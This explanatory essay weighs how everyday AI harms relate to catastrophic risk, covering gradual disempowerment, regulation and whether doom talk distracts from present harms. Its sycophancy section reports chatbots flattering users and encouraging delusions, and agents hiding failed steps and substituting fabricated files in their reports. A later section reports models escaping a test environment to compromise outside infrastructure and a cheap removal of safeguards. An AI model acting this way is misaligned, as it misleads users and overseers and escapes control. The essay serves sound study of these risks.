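*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs no triggering event. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the second reason because it has always held.

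A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and healthy. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. States funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems did most of the work and policing, every government could end up in that position. Elections might continue, but governments would risk much less by ignoring voters.

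This could happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defence may worry about a rival that doesn't. Every AI system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence. Chin classes this kind of risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, and concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen after deployment, through how society integrates AI and meets people's needs.

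Remedies for job loss can still leave people with little influence. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job. People can then afford to live, but they depend on the state for income, and the state no longer depends on their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder "relative" disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little say, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The researchers count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives.

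*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an early study of how this might begin, examines real conversations with chatbots for signs that people are giving up their own judgement. It suggests a link to society-wide disempowerment, because teams of humans and AI might outcompete people working alone by being more efficient, even while producing work that reflects human values less well. But it treats disempowerment on that scale as more permanent and structural than anything that happens in one conversation.

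The mechanisms differ in whether they need a separate shock and in what might interrupt them.

| Mechanism | What the lesser harm does | Separate shock needed? | What might interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Spreads until it is a disaster | No | Isolating the failure early |
| Risk factor | Makes another disaster likelier or worse | Yes | Preventing or preparing for that disaster |
| Accumulation | Weakens society together with other harms | Yes | Repairing damage between shocks |
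| Gradual disempowerment | Removes institutions' need for people | No | Keeping institutions answerable to people |

### A toy model of weakened institutions

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a risk factor could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a severe shock, such as a pandemic or a large cyberattack. With healthy institutions, 1% of shocks lead to a collapse from which society never recovers. The annual risk of collapse is then 10% × 1%, or 0.1%, and the risk over 20 years is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2.0%.

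Now suppose that disinformation and distrust have weakened institutions so much that 3% of shocks lead to collapse. Shocks are no more common than before, but the annual risk becomes 0.3%, and the 20-year risk is 1 − 0.997²⁰, or about 5.8%. Restoring the institutions would reduce the risk as much as preventing two-thirds of the shocks.

The calculation assumes that the chance of a shock is the same every year, that institutions are weak throughout, and that surviving one shock has no effect on the next. Different assumptions would change the answer considerably.

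| Assumption | 20-year risk of collapse |
|---|---|
| Healthy institutions throughout | 2.0% |
| Weak institutions throughout | 5.8% |
| Institutions weaken steadily, from 1% to 3% per shock | 3.9% |
| Weak institutions recover fully after five years | 3.0% |
| Weak institutions recover fully after the first shock they survive | 3.7% |
| Weak institutions, and shocks rise to 15% a year | 8.6% |

The model takes as inputs that AI weakens institutions and that it triples the chance of collapse, so it can't show that either is true. These assumptions are the main point in dispute. The model also leaves out growth and gradual disempowerment, neither of which needs a separate shock to lead to a catastrophe.

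### Do societies recover?

In the table, recovery removes about half of the added risk or more, so the risk depends a good deal on how well societies adapt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. largely ignore adaptation. According to Jedlička, every feedback loop in their scenarios makes things worse, and people watch their society decline without seriously fighting back. History suggests that people would fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023.

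This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, although governments respond by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest, but think that AI might let a state predict and stop it. The remaining disagreement is about whether resistance would work. Jedlička's own examples don't settle this, since the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, as Jedlička concedes. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from cases that turned out well. Societies have usually escaped technological traps so far, but they may not escape the next one.

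Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's societies are much more connected. COVID-19 spread from one region to the whole world and disrupted trade almost everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but it gives little reason to think that societies can't recover, because trade resumed and vaccines travelled through the same connections as the virus.

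Kulveit and colleagues have a better reply. They argue that harmful regimes and ideologies used to depend on living, cooperating people, so they failed if they treated those people badly enough. If AI removed that dependence, the long record of recovery would be weaker evidence about the future. But this applies only if AI replaces people in nearly all important work, so it doesn't support the claim that today's chatbots or hiring tools are leading to collapse.

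### Missing links and unmeasured thresholds

Most lesser harms have no obvious path to the end of civilisation. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications, and built the scenario from those that could affect whole systems. A biased hiring tool might start a chain of five steps: it shuts a group out of good jobs, the group's members come to distrust the government, they ignore instructions in an emergency, the emergency becomes a disaster, and the disaster becomes permanent. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would happen about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The true chances of the later steps are probably much lower.

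An accumulationist could reply that many harms worsen the same weakness. Fraud, fake videos and intrusive surveillance might all reduce trust in government, and their combined effect could matter even if each effect were small. This is a fair point, but it still needs evidence that trust is falling, that AI is responsible, and that the loss of trust would make an emergency worse. The Delphi experts' estimates can't provide that evidence because they cover separate categories of harm. The case for a link to catastrophe is stronger for insecure power grids or disinformation during a pandemic than for a biased hiring tool, which is worth fixing either way.

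Another weak point is that nobody knows where the threshold is. Kasirzadeh suggests finding it through expert opinion, past cases and constant monitoring, but leaves the measurement to others. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points for disempowerment among their open research questions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and warns that people may not notice they are losing control until they have already given it up.

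A threshold would matter more than anything else in the toy model. Suppose that once institutions pass some level of weakness, half of all severe shocks cause collapse. A society that crossed this threshold at the start would face a 20-year risk of about 64%, while one that stayed just short of it might still face 2%. An official who couldn't tell whether the country had crossed the threshold would learn very little from the calculation.

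Kasirzadeh replies to complaints about complexity by arguing that the accumulative account is more realistic than the paperclip scenario. That may be true, but a realistic account can still be too vague to test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some measures, such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make. These could show whether a society is moving toward catastrophe, even if they couldn't show how close it is.

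### Must an existential catastrophe be a decisive moment?

Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, rejects the idea that a combination of bad events can be an existential catastrophe. He says an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history", the point at which humanity failed. On this view, the accumulative hypothesis looks confused from the start.

Ord and Kasirzadeh disagree less than they seem to. Ord is describing the catastrophe itself, while Kasirzadeh is mainly explaining why the world was too fragile to survive it. Even Kasirzadeh's scenario has a decisive moment, when the power grids go down. Ord also recognises that dangers can build up slowly. He contrasts nuclear weapons, which pose a small risk of sudden disaster, with climate change, which results from everyone's small choices.

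Gradual disempowerment fits Ord's definition less easily, because there might be no single day on which humanity lost control. But that definition is open to argument. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys several alternatives, including definitions based on how things actually turn out and definitions based on the expected value lost when the catastrophe happens. If we use expected value, small losses can add up to an enormous one. A hundred events that each removed 1% of humanity's remaining prospects would leave only about 37% of them, even if no single event was decisive. Whether to call that a catastrophe is partly a choice of words, but preventing it would mean acting on the small losses either way.

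### Why accidents may not bring reform

The philosopher Vredenburgh draws out the practical consequences of the distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. The paper is a commentary on an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne about how humanity might survive powerful AI. They think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban, much as accidents at nuclear power stations turned people against nuclear power.

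Vredenburgh finds this plausible for decisive risks but less so for accumulative ones. Nuclear war is the model of a decisive risk, because a few people control the weapons and could use them deliberately. A financial crisis, which no single bank brings about, is the model of an accumulative risk. For decades before the 2008 crash, banks held less and less cash in reserve. When one ran short, it could borrow from another, so small failures did no lasting damage and gave regulators no reason to tighten the rules. By the time a failure was large enough to alarm anyone, the whole system was fragile.

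This is a reason to doubt the row in the table where institutions recover after the first shock they survive. People may instead take survival as proof that the system is sound. After the crash, stress tests became an important tool for central banks to estimate how a bank would cope with sudden losses. Vredenburgh would like something similar for societies that rely on AI, but says researchers have not yet developed it.

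Vredenburgh also argues that accumulative risk would remain even if AI stopped improving, since organisations could keep spreading existing systems through politics, finance and the armed forces. The precautionary principle can support either going ahead with AI or stopping, depending on how many decisions someone considers at once. Under the principle, roughly, nobody should choose a policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. A hospital considering one AI system will see a clear benefit and almost no risk to civilisation, so it can go ahead. A government considering all such decisions together may see a serious danger and want to stop.

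### From catastrophe back to ordinary harms

Catastrophes, and the fear of them, also cause lesser harms. AI didn't cause the COVID-19 pandemic, but the emergency surveillance that governments introduced during it left people with less privacy from AI. Kasirzadeh cites research finding that these measures sped up the adoption of AI monitoring.

Fear can do similar damage before anything has happened. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that Americans often justify the race to beat China in AI by predicting a dystopian future if China wins. Whether or not the prediction is right, believing it could lead governments to cut safety work and build autonomous weapons. Kulveit and colleagues describe a less dramatic example in the job market. If employers and students expect AI to take over a profession, they stop investing in training for it, so people may lose skills and careers before AI can do the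 work.

Jedlička calls the extreme case a "social singularity", a break in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI that may happen before such AI exists. Jedlička compares it to a bank run, in which customers ruin a healthy bank because they believe it is failing. Some opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to sabotage training data. Jedlička thinks such conflicts could grow violent, but could also stop the technology people fear, in which case predicting superhuman AI would have helped prevent it.

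Vredenburgh raises a moral problem with using small disasters to prevent a large one. Suppose a regulator believes that only an accident will persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI, and so enforces the safety rules loosely and waits. This might save many people, but it would use the people hurt in the accident as a means to that end without their consent. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change politicians' minds but not bad enough to end civilisation, and the regulator could not choose its size.

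## Do the same causes and remedies apply to both?

Two harms can share a cause even if neither leads to the other. A leaking roof may stain a ceiling and rot the beams above it. The stain doesn't cause the rot, but one repair deals with both. If AI harms are like this, governments could reduce lesser and catastrophic risks with the same measures, and the quarrel between the two camps would matter much less in practice.

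### The "common core"

Brauner and Chan (2023) made this argument in a TIME magazine article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Both were doctoral researchers who had helped write the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 and collect signatures for it. When critics told them that the statement distracted from present harms, the two replied that present harms and extinction risk have a "common core", and named two root causes.

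One shared cause is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Brauner and Chan describe a health system that wanted to give extra care to the patients who needed it most. Its algorithm used past spending to estimate need, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them, although nobody intended this. Brauner and Chan think a much more capable system with a goal slightly different from ours could disempower people or even wipe them out.

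The other shared cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles for efficiency, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to make organisations hand over more decisions to AI before anyone has checked it properly.

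The argument about competition is the more convincing of the two, since a company that skips one safety check to meet a deadline will probably skip others. The argument about design is weaker. The health system could replace spending with a better measure of illness, but that would not help control an AI system that was hiding its goals. Some harms also have little to do with faulty design. When a fraudster clones someone's voice, the software works as its makers intended. Brauner and Chan concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

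### Regulating every stage

Three law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), argued that catastrophic and lesser AI risks need the same regulation. Their essay for the legal website Lawfare, *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, called for oversight of design, training, deployment and any later modification. It summarises their article *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* in the *Arizona State Law Journal* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024). By "systemic" they mean regulating AI as a technology, including its development, as well as particular uses such as hiring.

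Two of the article's examples show why the stage matters, since a law that covered only hiring or lending would have addressed neither problem. In an OpenAI experiment, a programming error reversed the reward during training. Human raters had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to produce only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. In another case, researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The altered model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus, though Arbel and colleagues note that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a bioweapon.

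One proposal would require companies to get a licence before they develop a new AI system or use one in a new setting. To get it, a company might have to show that the system is safe, accurate and free of discrimination. Regulators could then look for both kinds of harm in one process, and legislators could amend an existing law when a new danger appeared.

Arbel and colleagues also warn that passing a separate law for each risk may be prohibitively difficult. But Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI. Legislatures can clearly pass separate laws, although these may leave gaps between them. A licence leaves gaps too, because a regulator who approves a general-purpose model can't foresee what every employer will do with it. Arbel and colleagues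 accept that some uses need their own laws.

### From flattery to concealment

We can test the common-core argument more strictly by taking one cause and asking how severe the harms it produces can become. Developers train chatbots partly on approval. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. If people give better ratings to answers that agree with them, the model becomes more likely to agree even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Institutional AI* (2026) points out that sycophancy is hard to detect because agreeable answers look helpful and pass the usual tests of helpfulness.

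In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several probable causes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

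Flattery also affects people's judgement in ordinary disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. The study did not measure whether they later apologised. Participants trusted the flattering chatbots more and preferred them, so a developer who trains on users' approval is likely to reinforce the flattery.

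The harm can be severe. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. Because many participants came from a support group and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions, the study can't show how common such cases are or that sycophancy caused the delusions.

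*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that even someone who weighs evidence perfectly can be misled in this way. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a user thinks a theory has a 10% chance of being true, and believes a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with it if it is true than if it is false. Each agreement doubles the odds, so five agreements raise them from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of about 78%. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the theory was true, the user has learned nothing about it. In the paper's model, making the chatbot stick to facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, because a chatbot can still mislead by choosing only the facts that suit the user.

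The same pressure might lead an AI agent to hide its failures from the person it works for. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents based on 11 models a set of 200 tasks with something wrong in each, such as a broken tool or a missing file. They scored every task as 1 for success or 0 for failure, and defined deception as

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

where g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report and τ is the full record of what it did. In other words, the report describes a success and the record shows a failure. When the researchers disabled the tools for reading a file, the agents failed to mention the problem in between 27.5% of cases (GPT-4.1) and 97.5% (Kimi-K2). Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote a fake one and saved it in its place.

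Some of this may be due to the design of the tests. Guo and colleagues found that strict answer formats, such as multiple choice, made deception much more frequent, and an agent that must pick an answer has little room to admit that it couldn't open the file. But newer models have made similar false reports. In *AgentDecept* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash couldn't attach a file, so it wrote replacement content and didn't mention the substitution in its report. *DecepEval* (2026) found more deception when the instructions gave the agent a reason to look successful. One agent was warned that its evaluation would drop if it honestly reported that the code was unmodified. This comes closest to approval-seeking, although the pressure came from the instructions rather than the training.

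Human supervision can also cause errors. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking models "Are you sure?" made them change their answers in 4–11% of cases. A supervisor who questions a correct answer to check for mistakes may therefore lead the model to replace it with a wrong one.

Training on approval explains only part of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training. Every base model, meaning one trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained as an assistant, deferred to claims in the user's question. Base models rarely gave up an answer when the user objected, but every model with later training did so. What looks like one failure may therefore have at least two causes,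 and a better reward signal might fix only one of them.

The evidence so far covers flattery, serious harm to some users, and false reports about small tasks. Approval training plausibly contributes to all three, but this is unproven. Guo and colleagues define deception as a mismatch between what an agent reports and what the record shows, so a finding of deception doesn't establish the agent's motive.

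Extrapolation begins with the step from fake files to a catastrophe. An AI system that manages a power grid might leave a growing fault out of its reports because reports of faults have received poor ratings, and engineers who trusted the reports might find out too late. But in the experiments, anyone who read the record could see what had happened. A catastrophe would require either that nobody checked the record or that the system could fool the people who did. An AI system that plotted against its overseers would be a further step, since seeking people's approval is different from trying to defeat them.

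### What safety researchers work on

If the two kinds of risk share technical causes, research on everyday systems should also be useful against larger dangers. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) sorted 383 AI safety papers by the type of risk each addressed. To select them, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, which returned 2,666 papers, and found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They then removed papers that were off the subject or too specific to one application.

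| Type of risk, most common first | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A system misclassifies images because some of its training data had wrong labels |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a model reached its answer |
| System misspecification | Designers get the system's requirements wrong |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | An agent breaks a safety limit while learning by trial and error |
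| Adversarial attacks | Someone tampers with the data to cause mistakes |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent tampers with its own reward or resists correction |

The few papers that dealt directly with existential risk were in the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, and that presenting it as a project to prevent extinction may drive away people who could contribute. They also find that some topics, such as resistance to tampering, matter for both current and future systems.

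The review's method favours this conclusion to some extent. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out most preprints, company research and online forums, where much of the work on existential risk appears. Its safety-related terms were variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", so it easily found papers on unreliable software but could miss papers on bias or fraud. The review is good evidence that safety research is about much more than extinction, but weaker evidence that it deals with the harms Gebru and colleagues had in mind, such as exploited workers and stolen data.

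### Five shared remedies

**Testing before release** can reveal both kinds of danger, but only if someone tests for both. When OpenAI reviewed the April 2025 update, the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The company also had checks for whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, but it had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the other results looked good and a small group of users liked the model, even though some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. It has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release.

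Tests for dangerous abilities can also cause harm themselves. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

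**Incident reporting** lets other people learn from a failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI told both the public and European regulators. By contrast, almost 300 cases of delusion have come to light through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people whom chatbots have harmed. Each case might look like a private misfortune, and the pattern is visible only when the cases are collected. A rule that required reports only of large single events would cover a major escape but miss all of these cases. One reporting office could handle both, but it would need to count small incidents as well as investigate big ones.

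**Outside audits** have already found bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan hope they could also catch AI systems that escape human control or copy themselves. These two kinds of audit need different evidence. An auditor of a hiring tool has to compare results across groups of applicants, while an auditor of an advanced model may need access to the model and its training records. For AI agents, the same evidence can serve both purposes. An auditor who compares an agent's final reports with its logs could find a fake medical record or a dangerous fault that the reports alone might not reveal.

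**Liability** makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to test more carefully. Families and users are already suing over chatbots. Arbel and colleagues add that a lawsuit over a small harm can give early warning of a badly designed system. Liability works less well against catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is about to release a system with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million. A precaution that cost $200 million and removed the danger would be worthwhile for society but not for the company. Liability also fails in the case of extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Arbel and colleagues want approval in advance partly because penalties may be too small to deter companies.

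**Whistleblower protection** helps when employees know something that tests and audits have missed. OpenAI published its testers' doubts about the April update, but another company might have kept them quiet. An engineer with legal protection could take such doubts to a regulator without losing their job. The benefit depends on what the law covers. A law limited to catastrophic dangers would protect someone who reported weak safeguards against bioweapons, but perhaps not someone who reported that a chatbot was encouraging delusions. A law limited to illegal conduct might not protect either of them.

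### Where remedies conflict

The conflicts are sharpest over open models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Developers can't recall downloaded copies, and the $200 experiment shows how cheaply someone can remove a model's safeguards. Arbel and colleagues would therefore restrict the most capable open models and allow smaller, vetted ones. Tokson and colleagues even consider it an advantage that laws against present harms might deter open-source development.

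But if only a few companies may release powerful models, everyone else depends on those companies. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* warned in 2023 that rules against future rogue AI would further entrench the industry leaders who were asking for those rules. Restricting releases could also hold back safety research. Yao and colleagues, for example, could trace sycophancy through the stages of training because developers had published models from each stage.

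A government that restricts open models may reduce the risk from weapons and cyberattacks but increase the risk that power becomes centralised. Both risks could be catastrophic, and the Delphi panel thought the second nearly as likely to become so as the first.

Users lose privacy when companies monitor their conversations for misuse. According to Moore and colleagues, OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers would look at conversations in which a user seemed likely to cause physical harm. A similar system could look for people planning a biological attack, but it would also flag many innocent people. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 were dangerous, a filter that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 495 dangerous users and about 500,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would read the conversations of roughly a thousand harmless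 users for each dangerous user they found.

Some monitoring is much less intrusive. Brauner and Chan suggest that governments track who is using very large amounts of computing power, which doesn't require anyone to read private messages. This might reveal that a company was training a powerful model, but it wouldn't identify a person asking an existing chatbot about pathogens. To find that person, a government would still have to decide how much of people's privacy to give up.

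Secrecy about dangerous abilities conflicts with public scrutiny. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be extremely careful about publishing details of a model's design and training, some of its test results and some of its output. This makes sense for instructions on making a virus. But a rejected job applicant would need test results and output to prove discrimination, and a company could describe embarrassing evidence as dangerous. Judges can examine sensitive documents in private, as Arbel and colleagues suggest, and regulators could give auditors confidential access. The public would then have to trust the judge or auditor, but much of the conflict would disappear, because few discrimination cases require evidence about how to make a pathogen.

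The two camps can most easily share remedies such as testing, incident reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. These all help people discover what AI systems are doing, which is useful whatever the size of the harm, though each needs separate tests or rules for separate dangers. Liability also applies to both kinds of harm, but it works much better against lesser ones. Governments face a trade-off when a remedy denies people something they value, such as a model they can run themselves or a private conversation. Better design can ease some of these trade-offs, but for open models it is hard to see a rule that would stop dangerous users without also giving more power to the companies that remain.

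## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Even a remedy that suits both kinds of harm needs policymakers' attention. A parliament holding a single inquiry into AI testing might spend all of it on bioweapons and never get to hiring tools. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thinks public debate is already neglecting issues in this way. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he told Mills in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026), before listing what people neglect as a result. He wants governments to encourage employers to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and fears that a panic about extinction will leave no room to discuss this.

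The distraction claim is that attention to catastrophic risk reduces the attention or resources that present harms receive. Kate Crawford made it in 2016, and *Nature*'s editors repeated it in 2023.

### The claim at its strongest

Many people worry about both extinction and bias, but the two subjects can still compete for a newspaper's front page, a committee's calendar or a foundation's annual budget. The stronger version of the claim rests on this competition. Extinction is more dramatic than a rejected job application, and famous scientists and rich executives vouch for the danger. Politicians and companies may also prefer the subject, because a rule about future systems requires little of them today. On this argument, present harms get less attention and money than they otherwise would.

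The words "than they otherwise would have" make the claim hard to test. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 stories about biased software last year and 150 this year. The claim could still be true, because the newspaper might have run 200 without the talk of extinction. A fall wouldn't prove the claim, since editors might have lost interest in the subject for other reasons.

The claim could also be true of budgets and false of public opinion, so it needs splitting up.

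| Where the distraction would happen | What would have to be true | What a researcher could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about catastrophe worry less about present harms | Survey experiments, and polls over time |
| Media coverage | Journalists run fewer stories about present harms | Stories on each subject, before and after a wave of warnings |
| Political agendas | Legislators give present harms less time | Hearings, speeches, bills and votes |
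| Money and staff | Funders and researchers leave present harms for catastrophic ones | Grants, job advertisements and career moves |

### Three experiments on public concern

The best evidence is about public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

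One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's capability to cause each outcome. This question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In Study 3 they asked all three questions. The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

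| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

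Only one figure in the table fits the distraction claim. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted P = 0.051). Study 3 is better evidence because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, whereas people in Study 2 rated only one statement of each kind. In Study 3, the effect was slightly positive. The published P-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of up to about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale remains possible, but a larger one is unlikely.

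Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the two kinds of harm about equally for impact, which is odd, because extinction would be worse than any amount of biased hiring. They probably weren't using the scale to compare the size of the harms, and similar impact ratings don't show which harm they think a government should deal with first.

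The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI hype, praised the paper and said he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, about policy as well as individual opinions. He thought the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other in policy, despite being unwilling to work together.

Polls can show what happens after years of warnings rather than five headlines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026. That same month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said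 they were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found concern about jobs.

Fear of extinction has risen, at least among liberals, without any obvious collapse in ordinary fears. This is weak evidence against distraction, because nobody knows how much people would have worried about jobs if they had never heard about extinction. A polling company could get stronger evidence by asking the same people about both every year. If talk of extinction does distract people, liberals should have lost some of their concern about present harms, compared with conservatives, as their fear of extinction grew.

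Concern about AI could also draw attention away from problems other than AI. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared climate change. The ranking doesn't show that one fear replaced the other, but climate campaigners might have more reason to complain about attention to AI than campaigners against AI bias have to complain about talk of extinction.

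### Why survey answers can't settle a budget

Suppose a legislative committee holds 20 days of hearings a year, ten on present harms and ten on catastrophic ones. After a wave of warnings, the chair gives catastrophe 15 days, which halves the time for present harms. Every member and voter may still rate bias eight out of ten as a concern, in which case a survey would detect no change.

Public opinion could also shift without affecting a committee's calendar, if the chair listens mainly to lobbyists. Either way, Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, which has no fixed total because a person can become more worried about everything, whereas a committee has a limited number of days each year.

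Their experiments were also brief, and reading five headlines once is different from hearing about extinction every week while stories about welfare algorithms stop appearing. Repetition might wear people out or gradually change which worries they consider sensible. Hoes's conclusion was more careful than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said only that debate about the distant future does not "automatically" make people less alert to today's problems.

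*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still treats the institutional question as open. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Both could be right, because the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, while the visibility gap concerns which experts get invited, which problems regulators study and which projects get funded.

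### What journalists cover

Catastrophe doesn't seem to take up enough space in the news to push out much coverage of other harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to sort the negative effects of AI reported by news outlets in 27 countries. Existential risks made up 1,647 of them, or about 3.5%. Even if each had replaced a report of some other harm, coverage of other harms would have been less than 4% higher without them.

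That limit is useful but rough, because it gives a front-page story and a passing remark the same weight. A dramatic warning could also influence what politicians discuss without getting much press coverage.

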